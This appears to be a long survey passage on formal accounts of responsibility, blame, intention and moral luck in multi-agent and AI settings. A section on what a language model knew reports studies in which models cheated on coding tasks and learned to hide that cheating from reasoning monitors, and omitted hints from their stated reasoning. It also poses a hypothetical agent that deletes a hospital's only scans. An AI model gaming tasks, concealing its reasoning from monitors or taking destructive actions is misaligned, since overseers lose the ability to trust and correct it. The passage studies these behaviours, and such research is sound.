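The simplest response is to accept that a group can be responsible when its members are not. The board and the governor could together have spared the prisoner, so they are responsible as a pair.

Scoring only individuals can miss responsibility that a group has. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) measures causal responsibility by how many of a person's possible moves others block, compared with how many would be open if those others stood still. In one simulation, a robot crosses the path of some pedestrians and collides with four of them. The robot and another pedestrian block the same two moves of one of the four. If either had stood still, the other would still have blocked both moves, so each scores zero individually, but they score above zero as a pair.

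But it can be too easy to hold a group responsible. In stit, a group could have prevented a harm if some combination of its members' choices would have ruled it out, even if the members had no way to agree on that combination. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, by Meir Friedenberg and Joseph Halpern, accounts for the difficulty of agreeing. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if at least ten overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. Each fisherman has almost no individual blame because he didn't think he could make much difference.

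The group's blame depends on what its members could have arranged and at what cost:

group blame = (reduction in the chance of harm) × (N − extra cost) / N

N is a number larger than any of the costs, and it sets how much cost matters. If several arrangements were possible, we use the one that gives the most blame. Suppose a system of fines would have cut the chance of losing the fish from 95% to 15%. If N is 100 and the fines have an extra cost of 20, the group's blame is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the fishermen speak different languages and the cost of agreeing is 95, the group's blame is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

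Even when a group is clearly to blame, we may still need to know what each member should answer for.

### Did anyone do less than their best?

Another response is to hold individuals responsible even when they could not have guaranteed a good outcome. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two studies of committees that do this, one by Braham and van Hees and the other by Duijf and Van De Putte. In both, agents are responsible for not taking the action that would have been most effective in preventing the outcome. By this standard, the board and the governor are each responsible, because supporting clemency was the most effective action available to either. All five senders and both shooters are also responsible.

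The committees in these studies face a *discursive dilemma*. Suppose three people judge a job candidate who must pass on teaching, research and administration. Each thinks the candidate fails on one criterion, a different one for each person. The candidate then passes every criterion by two votes to one, so the committee hires someone whom all three consider unsuitable. No member could have guaranteed a rejection. Given the others' votes, any member could have blocked the candidate by rejecting a second criterion, but it is hard to blame them for not voting against their own judgement.

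Braham and van Hees prove that such a committee has no gaps only if either one member is a dictator or responsibility is *fragmented*, with different people responsible for different aspects of the outcome.

Some responsibility gaps remain even if everyone does their best. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires a woman and a man in matching colours. Each owns a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate, arrive in three different colours, and are disqualified. No colour was a better choice than another, so nobody chose badly. Their mistake was not talking beforehand, which a model that starts when they get dressed leaves out. If we add an earlier moment when Ann could have phoned the others, and they would have followed her suggestion, she could have prevented the disqualification.

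A responsibility gap can also arise when we take knowledge into account. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) gives the example of Alice holding out a long and a short straw for Bob to pick from. If Bob draws the short straw, he is responsible by the usual test, because he could have avoided it by picking the other one. But he could not tell which straw was which. If we excuse him because he didn't know, nobody is responsible, since Alice could not control which straw he picked.

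### Responsible for the gap itself

*Higher-order responsibility*, an idea that Jiang and Naumov share with Shi, is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. If an assigned reviewer does not review a conference paper, the reviewer is responsible, but if nobody assigned a reviewer, the person who should have done so is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is.

Jiang and Naumov assume that each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and knows what earlier agents did. There are then several orders of responsibility:

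- An agent is *first-order* responsible if the harm occurred and, when its turn came, the agent had an action that would have excluded the harm whatever later agents did.
- An agent is *second-order* responsible if nobody is first-order responsible and the agent had an action that would have excluded this gap whatever later agents did.
- If nobody is second-order responsible either, we look for an agent who could have excluded *that* gap, and so on.

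Suppose factories A, B and C decide in turn whether to dump 20 kg of waste into a river, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish.

| Who dumps | Who is responsible | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Only C | C | first |
| B, but not A | B | second |
| A | A | third |

In the middle row, B could not have guaranteed that the fish survived, because C might have dumped anyway. But if B had held back, the fish could have died only through C's choice, and C would then have been first-order responsible.

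Jiang and Naumov prove that with *n* agents the gap always closes by order *n* if some combination of actions avoids the harm. It may close at a lower order, as when A has 20 kg but B and C have only 10 kg each, and second-order responsibility is enough.

Checking whether a given order is enough can be very hard. When a logical formula describes which combinations of actions are acceptable, the problem for order *d* is Π₂d₊₁-complete. For first-order responsibility, one has to check that *for every* harmful combination *there is* an agent with an action that avoids the harm *for every* later choice. Each further order adds two more alternating layers to these three, and computer scientists generally believe that each extra layer makes such problems harder.

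Jiang and Naumov prefer this approach to group responsibility because it can pick out one agent. If B and C both dump and A does not, the smallest group that could have saved the fish is B and C, but only B is second-order responsible. The approach does not always pick out one agent, however. If the five server agents choose in turn and all send requests, agents 1, 2 and 3 are all third-order responsible. If any one of them had not sent a request, the server could have failed only through a choice that made agent 4 or 5 first- or second-order responsible.

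Active responsibility gives a simpler answer when agents move one at a time and nothing depends on chance. Exactly one move then makes an avoidable harm unavoidable, and the agent who makes it is actively responsible. In every row of the table, this is the same factory that higher-order responsibility identifies. In the server example, only agent 3 is actively responsible, although agents 1 and 2 did the same thing.

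### Changing the procedure

Instead of changing the definition, we can change how the agents decide. If the salsa dancers choose in turn and can see earlier choices, the order determines who is first-order responsible for a disqualification:

| Order | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| All at once | nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

The last order avoids both the gap and diffusion. No order avoids both for clemency, because whoever refuses first leaves the other unable to save the prisoner.

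Jiang and Naumov give a test for whether a procedure avoids both problems. In each possible course of events, the choice of the first agent who can guarantee an acceptable outcome must determine whether the outcome is acceptable, whichever action that agent takes. If no agent ever gets this power, the outcome must be acceptable anyway. When Ann goes last, she can always match one of the men, and her choice determines the result. When Bob follows Ann, he can match her, but if he does not, Charles still can, so Bob and Charles are both responsible if neither matches her. The test is Π₂-complete, so it is easier in theory than testing for gaps alone, which is Π₃-complete.

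Gaps are harder to avoid if someone must be responsible for every result, good or bad. Naumov and Tao prove that a yes-or-no procedure in which everyone knows all earlier moves meets this requirement exactly when it is an *elected dictatorship*. In such a procedure, however events unfold, one agent can at some point guarantee either answer. In one of their examples, a dean can decide a question alone or hand it to a committee of three. The dean is responsible whatever the committee decides, which defeats one purpose of setting up a committee.

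Avoiding diffusion has a similar drawback. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that if agents act in turn, any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If there are only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. However, an elected dictatorship can still have diffusion. For example, the US Congress can always get its way by overriding a presidential veto, but if the president vetoes a bill and Congress does not override, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

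Diffusion of responsibility is sometimes desirable. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, want at least *k* agents to be responsible for every harmful outcome, so that each can guard against the others' mistakes. In their example, six factories stand around three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of two lakes, and the fish in a lake die if all four factories connected to that lake dump their waste there. If one AI agent chooses for all six factories, only that agent can prevent the harm. If one agent chooses for the first three factories and another for the last three, either agent can prevent the harm by spreading its factories' waste evenly.

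Mohsen and Naumov prove that if the decisions can be divided among agents so that every harm has *k* responsible agents, then *k* agents are enough for such a division. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding one. Having *k* responsible agents is a weaker safeguard if the agents are copies of one model, because they may all make the same mistake.

### Dividing blame into shares

Assigning each agent a numerical share of the blame avoids the choice between blaming nobody and blaming everyone. Friedenberg and Halpern divide a group's blame using the Shapley value, the averaging method that Mu and Najib applied to the two cars in the snow.

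Suppose factories A, B and C have 20 kg, 10 kg and 10 kg of waste, all three dump it at the same time, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. No factory is individually responsible under any passive definition, since any two factories have enough waste to kill the fish without the third. To find the Shapley value, we add the factories in every order and note which one brings the total to 15 kg or more.

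| Order | Which factory makes the total lethal |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

A's share is 4/6, or two thirds, and B and C get one sixth each. The shares are the same if we instead start with all three dumping and note which factory saves the fish by holding back.

Friedenberg and Halpern justify this method with three axioms:

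- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- *Symmetry*: renaming the agents makes no difference to their shares.
- *Strong monotonicity*: if an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large.

The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies all three. But the shares also depend on whose beliefs and costs we use. In one example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven, and five members vote no. Two of the five have the same beliefs about the other members, but changing her vote would cost one 2,000 and the other 500. Judged by their own costs, the first member's blame is about 0.073 and the second's about 0.120. Another member with the same beliefs and costs as the first voted *yes*, but still gets 0.022 because she could have pressured her colleagues. These figures come from different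 assumptions, so they are not shares of one total.

### Shares when chance also acts

Mu and Najib define responsibility for a *strategy profile*, which specifies how likely each agent is to take each action. Their yes-or-no definition applies the NESS test to strategies instead of single actions. If neither of two cars brakes and a crash is certain as a result, both are responsible. If the chance of a crash were only 90%, neither would be responsible, because nothing would guarantee the crash.

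Their numerical measure does not need a guarantee. For any group J, let *v*(J) be the lowest possible chance of the harm if the members of J keep to their strategies and everyone else does their best to prevent the harm. An agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley share of *v*. The total to divide is *v*(everyone) − *v*(nobody), which is the part of the risk that the agents could have avoided. If turning left makes a car certain to be late and turning right carries a 20% risk, a driver who turns left is responsible to degree 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is assigned to nobody. Likewise, if both cars in the snow brake, each has degree zero, even if they slide into each other.

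Mu and Najib also state that an agent's degree for a broader outcome is never lower than for a narrower one, provided the broader outcome is avoidable. A robot with three options is a counterexample. The first option certainly breaks a vase, the second certainly loses it, and the third breaks it half the time and otherwise leaves it safe. The robot picks the first. Its degree for "the vase is broken" is 1, because it could have ruled this out by losing the vase. Its degree for "the vase is broken or lost" is only 0.5, because even the best option carried a 50% risk. The proof shows that each group's *v* is at least as high for the broader outcome, but the shares depend on differences between these values, which can shrink. The degrees in this example are reasonable, so the proposed rule should be rejected.

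### Does a share measure anything?

Other plausible rules cannot all hold together. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, consider two self-driving cars that approach each other and crash unless both swerve to their own right or both to their own left. The second car does not know which way the first is going. They consider three rules for scoring its choice:

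- It scores 0 if its action makes a good outcome certain and any other action would make a bad one certain.
- It scores 1 if its action makes a bad outcome certain and any other action would make a good one certain.
- The same action scores the same in situations that the agent cannot tell apart.

Going right must score 0 for the second car if the first car goes right, and 1 if the first car goes left. But the second car cannot tell these situations apart, so the scores should be equal. Any measure must therefore give up at least one rule, and measures that give up different rules disagree. In this example, a measure of risk-taking gives each car 1, while a measure of negligence gives each 0.

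The efficiency axiom is also questionable. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss an objection by the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the taste of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, not from a fixed amount contributed by each. If blame is like that, there is no total to divide. Efficiency also makes each agent's share shrink as more agents join in. The server's three senders each have a share of one third, but if all five agents send requests, each share falls to one fifth. Few people would accept that a murderer is less to blame for having more accomplices.

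Shares make more sense when there is something to divide, such as a bill for damages. Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to legal cases where the damage each party does depends on what earlier parties did, and found that the results fit some past rulings. Even in such cases, courts sometimes make each party liable for the full amount, so that the victim can recover it from whoever is able to pay. The shares then matter only when that party tries to recover money from the others. Charging factory A two thirds of the cost of restocking the river is a clear and defensible rule, but saying that A is two thirds to blame for the dead fish adds little beyond the assumptions behind the calculation.

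## What must an AI agent have known or intended to be to blame?

Most of the definitions so far depend on what an agent could have brought about or prevented, and leave out what it knew. Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, describes a train passenger who unknowingly carries a contagious disease, sits down next to someone and fatally infects him. The passenger's choice of seat guaranteed the infection, and another seat would have avoided it, so he is actively responsible. But hardly anyone would blame him, because he did not know he was infecting anyone.

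### Having a safe option and knowing which one it is

*Epistemic stit* adds an operator for knowledge. K_Aφ means "A knows that φ", which is true when φ holds in every world that A cannot rule out. Some of these worlds may already be impossible, though A does not know it.

Suppose a patient will die unless robot A gets medicine out of a locked safe. A has time to enter only one three-digit code. Someone set the code to 347 last week, but A does not know this.

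- ◇[A]*open* is true, because entering 347 guarantees that the safe opens.
- K_A◇[A]*open* is also true. A knows that one of the 1,000 codes works, whichever it is.
- ◇K_A[A]*open* is false. If A enters 347, it cannot tell whether it is in a world where the code is 347 or one where it is 512.

A enters 220, and the patient dies. A is passively responsible with the others' choices left free, because it had a choice that would have excluded the death. But it did not know which choice that was, so it could not *knowingly* have excluded the death. The same lack of knowledge excused Bob when he drew the short straw.

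Broersen also assumes that agents cannot know what others are choosing at the same moment. More generally, an agent can know only the results that its choice guarantees. So if a robot carries a vase outside when the forecast gives a 99% chance of rain, and the rain ruins the vase, the robot did not ruin it *knowingly*. Causing harm that was likely but not certain has to count as taking a risk.

### Levels of guilty mind

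Criminal lawyers distinguish a guilty act from a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. Broersen takes five levels from American law, starting with the most culpable:

- **Purposefully:** the person aims at the conduct that the law forbids.
- **Knowingly:** the person is certain that the conduct will lead to the result.
- **Recklessly:** the person is aware of the circumstances but does what a law-abiding person would not.
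- **Negligently:** the person is unaware of the consequences, but a reasonable person would have been aware.
- **Strict liability:** the person's state of mind is irrelevant.

Broersen expresses several of these as obligations. Each has a test, and any choice that meets the test guarantees a violation. In the table, φ is the lawful outcome, such as "the neighbour stays healthy".

| Level | The agent violates the obligation if | Test |
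|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | it does not guarantee the lawful outcome | ¬[A]φ |
| Recklessly | it does not knowingly guarantee the lawful outcome | ¬K_A[A]φ |
| Between recklessly and knowingly | it knows that it does not guarantee the lawful outcome | K_A¬[A]φ |
| Knowingly | it knowingly guarantees the opposite | K_A[A]¬φ |

The test for recklessness is too broad. It counts the infected passenger as reckless because he did not knowingly keep his neighbour healthy, and for the same reason it counts a healthy passenger who cannot rule out being infected. Broersen explains recklessness as doing something that one *knows* does not exclude an unlawful outcome, which fits the third test better. Neither passenger meets the third test, because for all each of them knows, he is healthy and every seat is safe.

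Broersen treats negligence like strict liability, since what the agent actually knew makes no difference in either case. In a later thesis, Ramírez Abarca represents negligence with a second, "reasonable" agent who would have known that the conduct leads to harm. To use this for AI, someone has to decide what a reasonable system would know.

### Adding intention and duty

Broersen left out purpose because his logic had no operator for intention. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) adds one, along with operators for belief and several kinds of duty. An intention in this logic is a set of outcomes the agent aims at. The formula I_Aφ is true when φ holds in every outcome of at least one such set. An agent's intentions must be compatible with one another.

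The logic has three categories of responsibility. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, defines them as follows for agents that bring something about:

| Category | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [A]φ ∧ ◇[A]¬φ | A guaranteed φ and could have prevented it |
| Informational | K_A[A]φ ∧ ◇K_A[A]¬φ | A knowingly guaranteed φ and could knowingly have prevented it |
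| Motivational | K_A[A]φ ∧ I_A[A]φ ∧ ◇K_A[A]¬φ | the same, and A intended to guarantee φ |

Each category also has a passive form for omissions. The causal form is the familiar passive responsibility with the others free. The other two require that φ happened, that A knowingly (and, for the last category, intentionally) did not prevent it, and that A could knowingly have prevented it.

Ramírez Abarca applies these categories to a driver approaching a crossing, where a traffic officer is holding up a stop sign for schoolchildren. In all three versions the car keeps going:

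- **Unknowingly.** Someone has hacked the car so that the brake pedal accelerates. The driver presses it, and the car speeds up. The driver guaranteed that the car kept going, and could have stopped it with the handbrake, but did not know what pressing the pedal would do. The responsibility is only causal.
- **Knowingly.** A gunman in the car threatens to shoot the driver's family unless the driver keeps going. The driver does so knowingly but, on this account, without intending to. The responsibility is causal and informational.
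- **On purpose.** Nobody interferes, and the driver simply chooses not to stop. The responsibility is causal, informational and motivational.

Blame increases from the first version to the third, but only because the driver had a duty to stop. The same formulas would also describe someone who had no such duty, such as a person who knowingly and intentionally left a footprint on a busy road.

The logic distinguishes two kinds of duty. An agent *objectively* ought to do what all its best options achieve given the facts, and *subjectively* ought to do what all its best options achieve given what it can tell. In one example, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts and a flood is coming. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers do not know which shaft the miners are in, so they have an objective duty to block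 a shaft but no subjective duty to do so. If they block neither and one miner dies, Ramírez Abarca considers them less blameworthy than if they had had both duties.

Most people would go further and say that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. The logic does not imply this, because it rules out an option only if another is better whatever the facts. That is not true of any of the three options, so all of them count as subjectively best. Adding probabilities gives a clearer answer, which is to block a shaft only if the miners are more than 90% likely to be in it.

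### Two problems with the formulas

Ramírez Abarca calls these definitions lenient, and the locked safe illustrates this. Suppose robot A does not touch the keypad. It knows the safe will stay shut, and it could have entered the right code. But it could not *knowingly* have opened the safe, so it is not informationally responsible. A robot that does not try therefore has the same excuse as one that guesses wrong.

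The 2022 version requires only K_A[A]φ, which separates the two robots. The idle one knows that the safe will stay shut, but the one that enters 220 does not. However, this simpler formula also makes agents responsible for anything they know to be settled, including arithmetic. One of the weaker conditions that Ramírez Abarca mentions avoids both problems:

K_A[A]φ ∧ K_A◇¬φ

This means that A knowingly guaranteed φ and knew φ was avoidable. It holds for the idle robot, but not for the unlucky guesser or for arithmetic.

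The second problem is that the logic cannot separate an aim from a side effect the agent knows is unavoidable. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes Louis, who plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus and get an inheritance while Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. If Louis knows that Rufus cannot die without Sibella dying too, every set of outcomes in which Rufus dies is also one in which Sibella dies. The stit logic therefore implies that Louis intends to kill both.

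Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask instead whether Louis would still have planted the bomb if it had made no difference to a given outcome. He would have planted it even if it made no difference to whether Sibella died, but not if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, so he intended only Rufus's death. This test fails if Louis wanted both dead and either death was reason enough to plant the bomb. He would then have planted it even if it made no difference to one of the deaths, so the test would wrongly imply that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes such that he would have had no reason to plant the bomb if it made no difference to any of them. Here that set contains both deaths.

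### Definitions that ask less of the agent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness requires neither knowledge nor intention. It measures how much the agent could have reduced the chance of harm, scaled down for any extra cost, and is the one-agent version of the formula that Friedenberg and Halpern used for the fishermen. Suppose pulling a lever would reduce one person's chance of death from 100% to 20% but could not save five others. If pulling it has no cost, an agent that leaves it alone is blameworthy to degree 0.8 for the one person's death and 0 for the other five.

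The probabilities used to assess blame can differ from those the agent had in mind. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may not have read the warnings about a drug. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities that the warnings supported.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, proposes a definition that needs only a minimal notion of agency. An AI system controls an action if the action results from the correct operation of its program. The system is then responsible for an outcome if two further conditions hold:

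1. The action caused the outcome. Beckers uses a version of the NESS test that follows chains of causes and checks that another action would not have led to the outcome by the same route.
2. The system believed that another action would have made the outcome less likely. Alternatively, it believed that another action would have left the outcome equally likely but made the system less likely to cause it.

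The second half of condition 2 covers a soldier in a firing squad who is certain that the others will kill the prisoner. If the soldier had held fire, the death would have been no less likely, but the soldier would not have caused it. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, in which a weight α determines how much avoiding causation counts. This soldier's degree is exactly α, a number that the modeller chooses.

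Beckers puts the chance of the outcome first because an agent that only wanted to avoid causing an outcome could end up guaranteeing it. In one such case, a bomb explodes if either of two switches is on. An assassin controls one switch and thinks there is a 60% chance that someone else will turn on the other. Because of how the detonators are wired, turning on his switch makes the explosion certain but gives him only a 40% chance of causing it. If he leaves it off, the bomb has a 60% chance of exploding, but he also has a 60% chance of causing the explosion, because leaving the switch off would be one of its causes.

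To compare the three accounts, suppose the driver hits a child, having believed that driving on carried a 90% risk of this and that stopping carried none. Stopping with the gunman in the car has a cost of 80, and N, which sets how much cost matters, is 100.

| Version | Ramírez Abarca: responsibility for driving on | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner: blame for the injury | Beckers: responsible for the injury? |
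|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked pedals | causal | 0 | no |
| Gunman | causal and informational | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | yes |
| On purpose | all three | 0.9 | yes |

The driver with the hacked pedals expected to stop, so the last two accounts excuse that driver completely. Beckers does not distinguish the other two versions, because he treats responsibility as a condition for blame and leaves costs to a later judgement. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish them by cost. They would also say that the driver with the gunman intended to drive on, if refusing counts as a real option, but did not intend to hurt anyone. This seems more accurate than saying that the driver did not intend to drive on.

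### What could show that a language model knew?

Even Beckers's minimal agent has beliefs about how likely an outcome is. A program that calculates explicit probabilities records these beliefs, but a language model usually does not. If a company asks an agent based on a language model to free up disk space, and it deletes the only copy of a hospital's scans, there will usually be no recorded probability to help show whether the agent knew that there was no backup.

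We could define the agent's knowledge by its inputs, treating worlds as indistinguishable to it only if they fit everything it had read. If it had opened a file stating that the scans had no backup, it would then know that they had none. This gives K_A a precise but unrealistic meaning, because the agent would also know every logical consequence of its inputs, including anything it could work out only by combining two lines from a long manual. As with the doctor and the warnings, inputs are therefore better evidence of what the agent *should* have known, and so of negligence, than of what it did know.

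Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. If the agent wrote "there is no backup, so this will destroy the scans", that would be strong evidence that it knew. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that it didn't know. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

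Training can make written reasoning less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that reading a model's reasoning was a good way to catch it cheating on coding tasks. But when they penalised the model heavily for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models struggle to hide their reasoning when a task is too hard to do without writing it out. The absence of any mention of a harm is therefore better evidence of innocence when the harm would have taken complicated planning than when it would have taken very little, as with deleting a folder.

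A third source of evidence is how the agent behaves when we change the situation. We could run it many times in copies of the system, some with a note that the scans have a backup and others with a note that they do not. If it deletes the scans only when they have a backup, the note evidently affects its choice. If it deletes them equally often in both cases, it may have missed the note, or understood it and ignored it. We could then ask the agent, just before it deletes the folder, whether a backup exists. A correct answer would show that the information was available to the agent, but not that the agent used it.

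We could base a similar experiment on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intention. We would make the disk space available in advance, so that deleting the scans no longer achieves anything. If the agent then leaves them alone, it was probably trying to free up space, and losing the scans was a side effect. If it still deletes them, we need another explanation. These tests measure a tendency across many runs, so they are indirect evidence about the run that did the damage.

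### Can an AI system be to blame at all?

Even if the evidence shows that the agent knew the scans had no backup, had a duty to protect them and deleted them anyway, people disagree about whether it is to blame. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) compares AI systems to companies, since both are non-human agents that pursue goals, and tentatively argues that both could be responsible moral agents under certain conditions. If we can blame a company for something that none of its employees decided alone, then an agent does not have to be human to be blamed.

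Danaher (2016) argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that when someone does serious harm, people want to punish a wrongdoer who deserves it, and a robot is not a suitable target. Engineers can retrain or switch off the agent that deleted the scans, but neither is likely to count as punishment. A language model may be open to blame if blaming means identifying a faulty decision and demanding that its source change. But if blame implies that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, knowledge and intention as these formulas define them are not enough to make an agent blameworthy.

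Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argues that it may be unfair to blame the people behind a learning machine for what it does. We normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that changes its own behaviour as it learns can act in ways that nobody could predict or control. According to Matthias, society must then either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

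One reply comes from Nyholm (2018), who argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that self-driving cars and military robots act in collaboration with people who start, supervise and manage them, and that we should usually look for responsibility among those people.

Ramírez Abarca's formulas suggest another reply. Let D be the company that deployed the agent, and let φ be "the agent deletes records that have no backup". D is informationally responsible, in the passive form, if

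φ ∧ K_D¬[D]¬φ ∧ ◇K_D[D]¬φ

In other words, the deletion happened, D knew that deploying the agent did not rule it out, and D could knowingly have ruled it out by not deploying the agent. D only needs to have known that the agent could make this kind of deletion, even if D did not predict this particular one. That knowledge is hard to deny when the agent is a language model with permission to delete files.

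This reply does not cover kinds of harm that D had no idea the agent could cause, so part of Matthias's gap remains. The reply also applies to anyone who knowingly sells something that might cause harm, including every carmaker. So whether D is to blame depends on its duties, such as testing the agent, limiting its permissions and keeping backups. If D did everything it reasonably should have done, it could still have to pay for the lost scans under strict liability, but that would not make it blameworthy.

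## Should good or bad luck in the outcome change the blame?

Two agents can know the same things and make the same choice, yet only one of them does any harm. In an example from Broersen's 2014 paper on lucky outcomes, two men each drink ten beers and drive home very carefully, knowing they are taking a risk. After a kilometre the police stop the first man, measure 0.15% alcohol in his blood and fine him 300 euros. The second man has the same blood alcohol level, but after a kilometre he hits and kills someone crossing the road, and a court convicts him of involuntary manslaughter.

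Most people blame the second driver more, but most also accept the *control principle*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) calls it: we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors under their control. Neither driver controlled whether someone would step into the road, so the principle implies that they are equally to blame. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel set out this conflict in two papers in the 1970s. *Moral luck*, a phrase Williams expected to sound like an oxymoron, occurs when a moral judgement of someone is correct even though it depends significantly on something beyond that person's control.

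Broersen points out that the conflict affects people who judge acts by their consequences as well as those who think morality is about intentions. Suppose someone kills one person with good reason to expect that this will save several others, but the others die anyway. People will probably condemn the killer, although the choice was right by his own standard when he made it.

### Which kinds of luck can stit represent?

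Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck:

- **Outcome luck** is luck in how things turn out, as with the two drivers.
- **Circumstantial luck** is luck in the situations one faces. Nagel compares a Nazi collaborator with a man of the same character whose company moved him to Argentina in 1929.
- **Constitutive luck** is luck in one's character and abilities.
- **Causal luck** is luck in how earlier events determine what one does, which Nagel regards as the problem of free will.

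Stit represents outcome luck easily, because an agent's choice usually leaves several worlds open. It represents circumstantial luck only in part. A stit model can show that the collaborator and the man in Argentina reach different moments with different choices available. It cannot show what the man in Argentina would have done in Germany, because it lists an agent's choices without predicting which one the agent would make. Basic stit cannot represent constitutive luck, because its agents have no character. Causal luck does not arise, because stit treats every listed choice as one that the agent could really make. *Deontic Agency and Moral Luck* (Meder 2018) surveys all four kinds and also concentrates on outcomes.

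We can turn the control principle, as it applies to outcomes, into a test for definitions of responsibility. Let R mean "A is responsible". The definition leaves no room for outcome luck if R has the same truth value in every world of A's choice:

R → [A]R

Both passive definitions fail this test. When robot A carries the vase outside, its choice leaves four worlds open. Under the definition that holds the others' actions fixed, A is passively responsible in only one of them.

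| World | Robot B | Weather | Vase | Is A responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | carries | rain | ruined | no |
| w2 | carries | dry | intact | no |
| w3 | leaves it | rain | ruined | yes |
| w4 | leaves it | dry | intact | no |

A does the same thing in all four worlds, but it is not responsible in w4, because of the weather, or in w1, because B carried the vase too.

The role of luck is clearer in the definition that leaves the other agents free, φ ∧ ◇[A]¬φ. Whether A had a safe option is the same in all the worlds, so once A has chosen, A's responsibility depends only on whether φ happens. Any definition that requires the harm to occur makes responsibility depend on luck in this way if the agent's choice left the harm to chance. Streit's probabilistic versions do too. Active responsibility does not, but only because it never applies to a harm that the agent left to chance.

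Hiller and Heitzig use an example in which it seems wrong to hold an agent responsible only if the harm occurs. One agent may or may not load a gun before handing it to a second agent, who does not know whether it is loaded and can shoot an innocent person with it. If the second agent fires and the gun is empty, nobody dies, so the agent is not responsible under any definition that requires a death. Hiller and Heitzig argue that this agent should still bear full responsibility, because the gun might have been loaded.

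### Broersen's drunk driver

Broersen judges a choice by its *chance of success*, which is how likely the agent believes the choice is to lead to a given result, so the actual outcome does not affect the judgment. [A≥c]φ means "A makes a choice that, as A believes, has a chance of at least c of leading to φ". To calculate this chance, we multiply, for each possible world, the probabilities A assigns to what each of the other agents, including nature, will do.

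Suppose A carries the vase and, as before, believes there is a 50% chance that B carries it and a 30% chance that it rains. The vase is ruined in two worlds, w1 and w3, which each have a chance of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Together that makes 0.3, so [A≥0.3]*ruined* is true. It is also true in the dry worlds, since it depends only on A's choice and beliefs.

Broersen also defines *attempt*. An agent attempts φ when two conditions hold:

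- none of its other choices has a higher chance of leading to φ;
- at least one of them has a lower chance.

An attempt can fail, and nobody can attempt both φ and its opposite with the same choice. But the name "attempt" is misleading because it applies whatever the agent is trying to do. A "attempts" to ruin the vase by carrying it, because carrying it gives a 30% chance of ruin and leaving it alone gives 15%.

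The drunk driver would have the same problem if his only options were to drive or take a taxi. Driving would then be the option most likely to kill someone, so he would count as attempting to kill. Broersen avoids this by adding a third option with the highest chance of hitting someone or being stopped by the police. The driver does not take it, so he counts as negligent but as attempting neither outcome. But his attitude is the same with or without the third option, so whether he attempts to kill should not depend on it. Under this definition, a person can become guilty of an attempt because a worse option was missing, which is a kind of circumstantial luck.

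To add norms, Broersen follows the logician Alan Anderson and uses a special statement, *Viol*, which is true wherever the agent has violated a rule. The moral prohibition on taking a risk of at least k that φ happens is

□([A≥k]φ → [A≥1]*Viol*)

In words, if A takes such a risk, a violation is certain. The legal prohibition requires the harm to happen as well:

□([A≥k]φ → [A≥1](φ → *Viol*))

The driver believes he has a 40% chance of being stopped by the police, a 10% chance of hitting someone, and a 50% chance of getting home without trouble.

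| What happens | Chance | Moral violation? | Legal violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The police stop him | 40% | yes | yes |
| He hits someone | 10% | yes | yes, a more serious one |
| He gets home | 50% | yes | no |

Broersen concludes that outcomes involve legal luck but not moral luck. The man who gets home is lucky, but he has done the same moral wrong as the man who kills someone. On this view, people believe in moral luck because they confuse morality with law.

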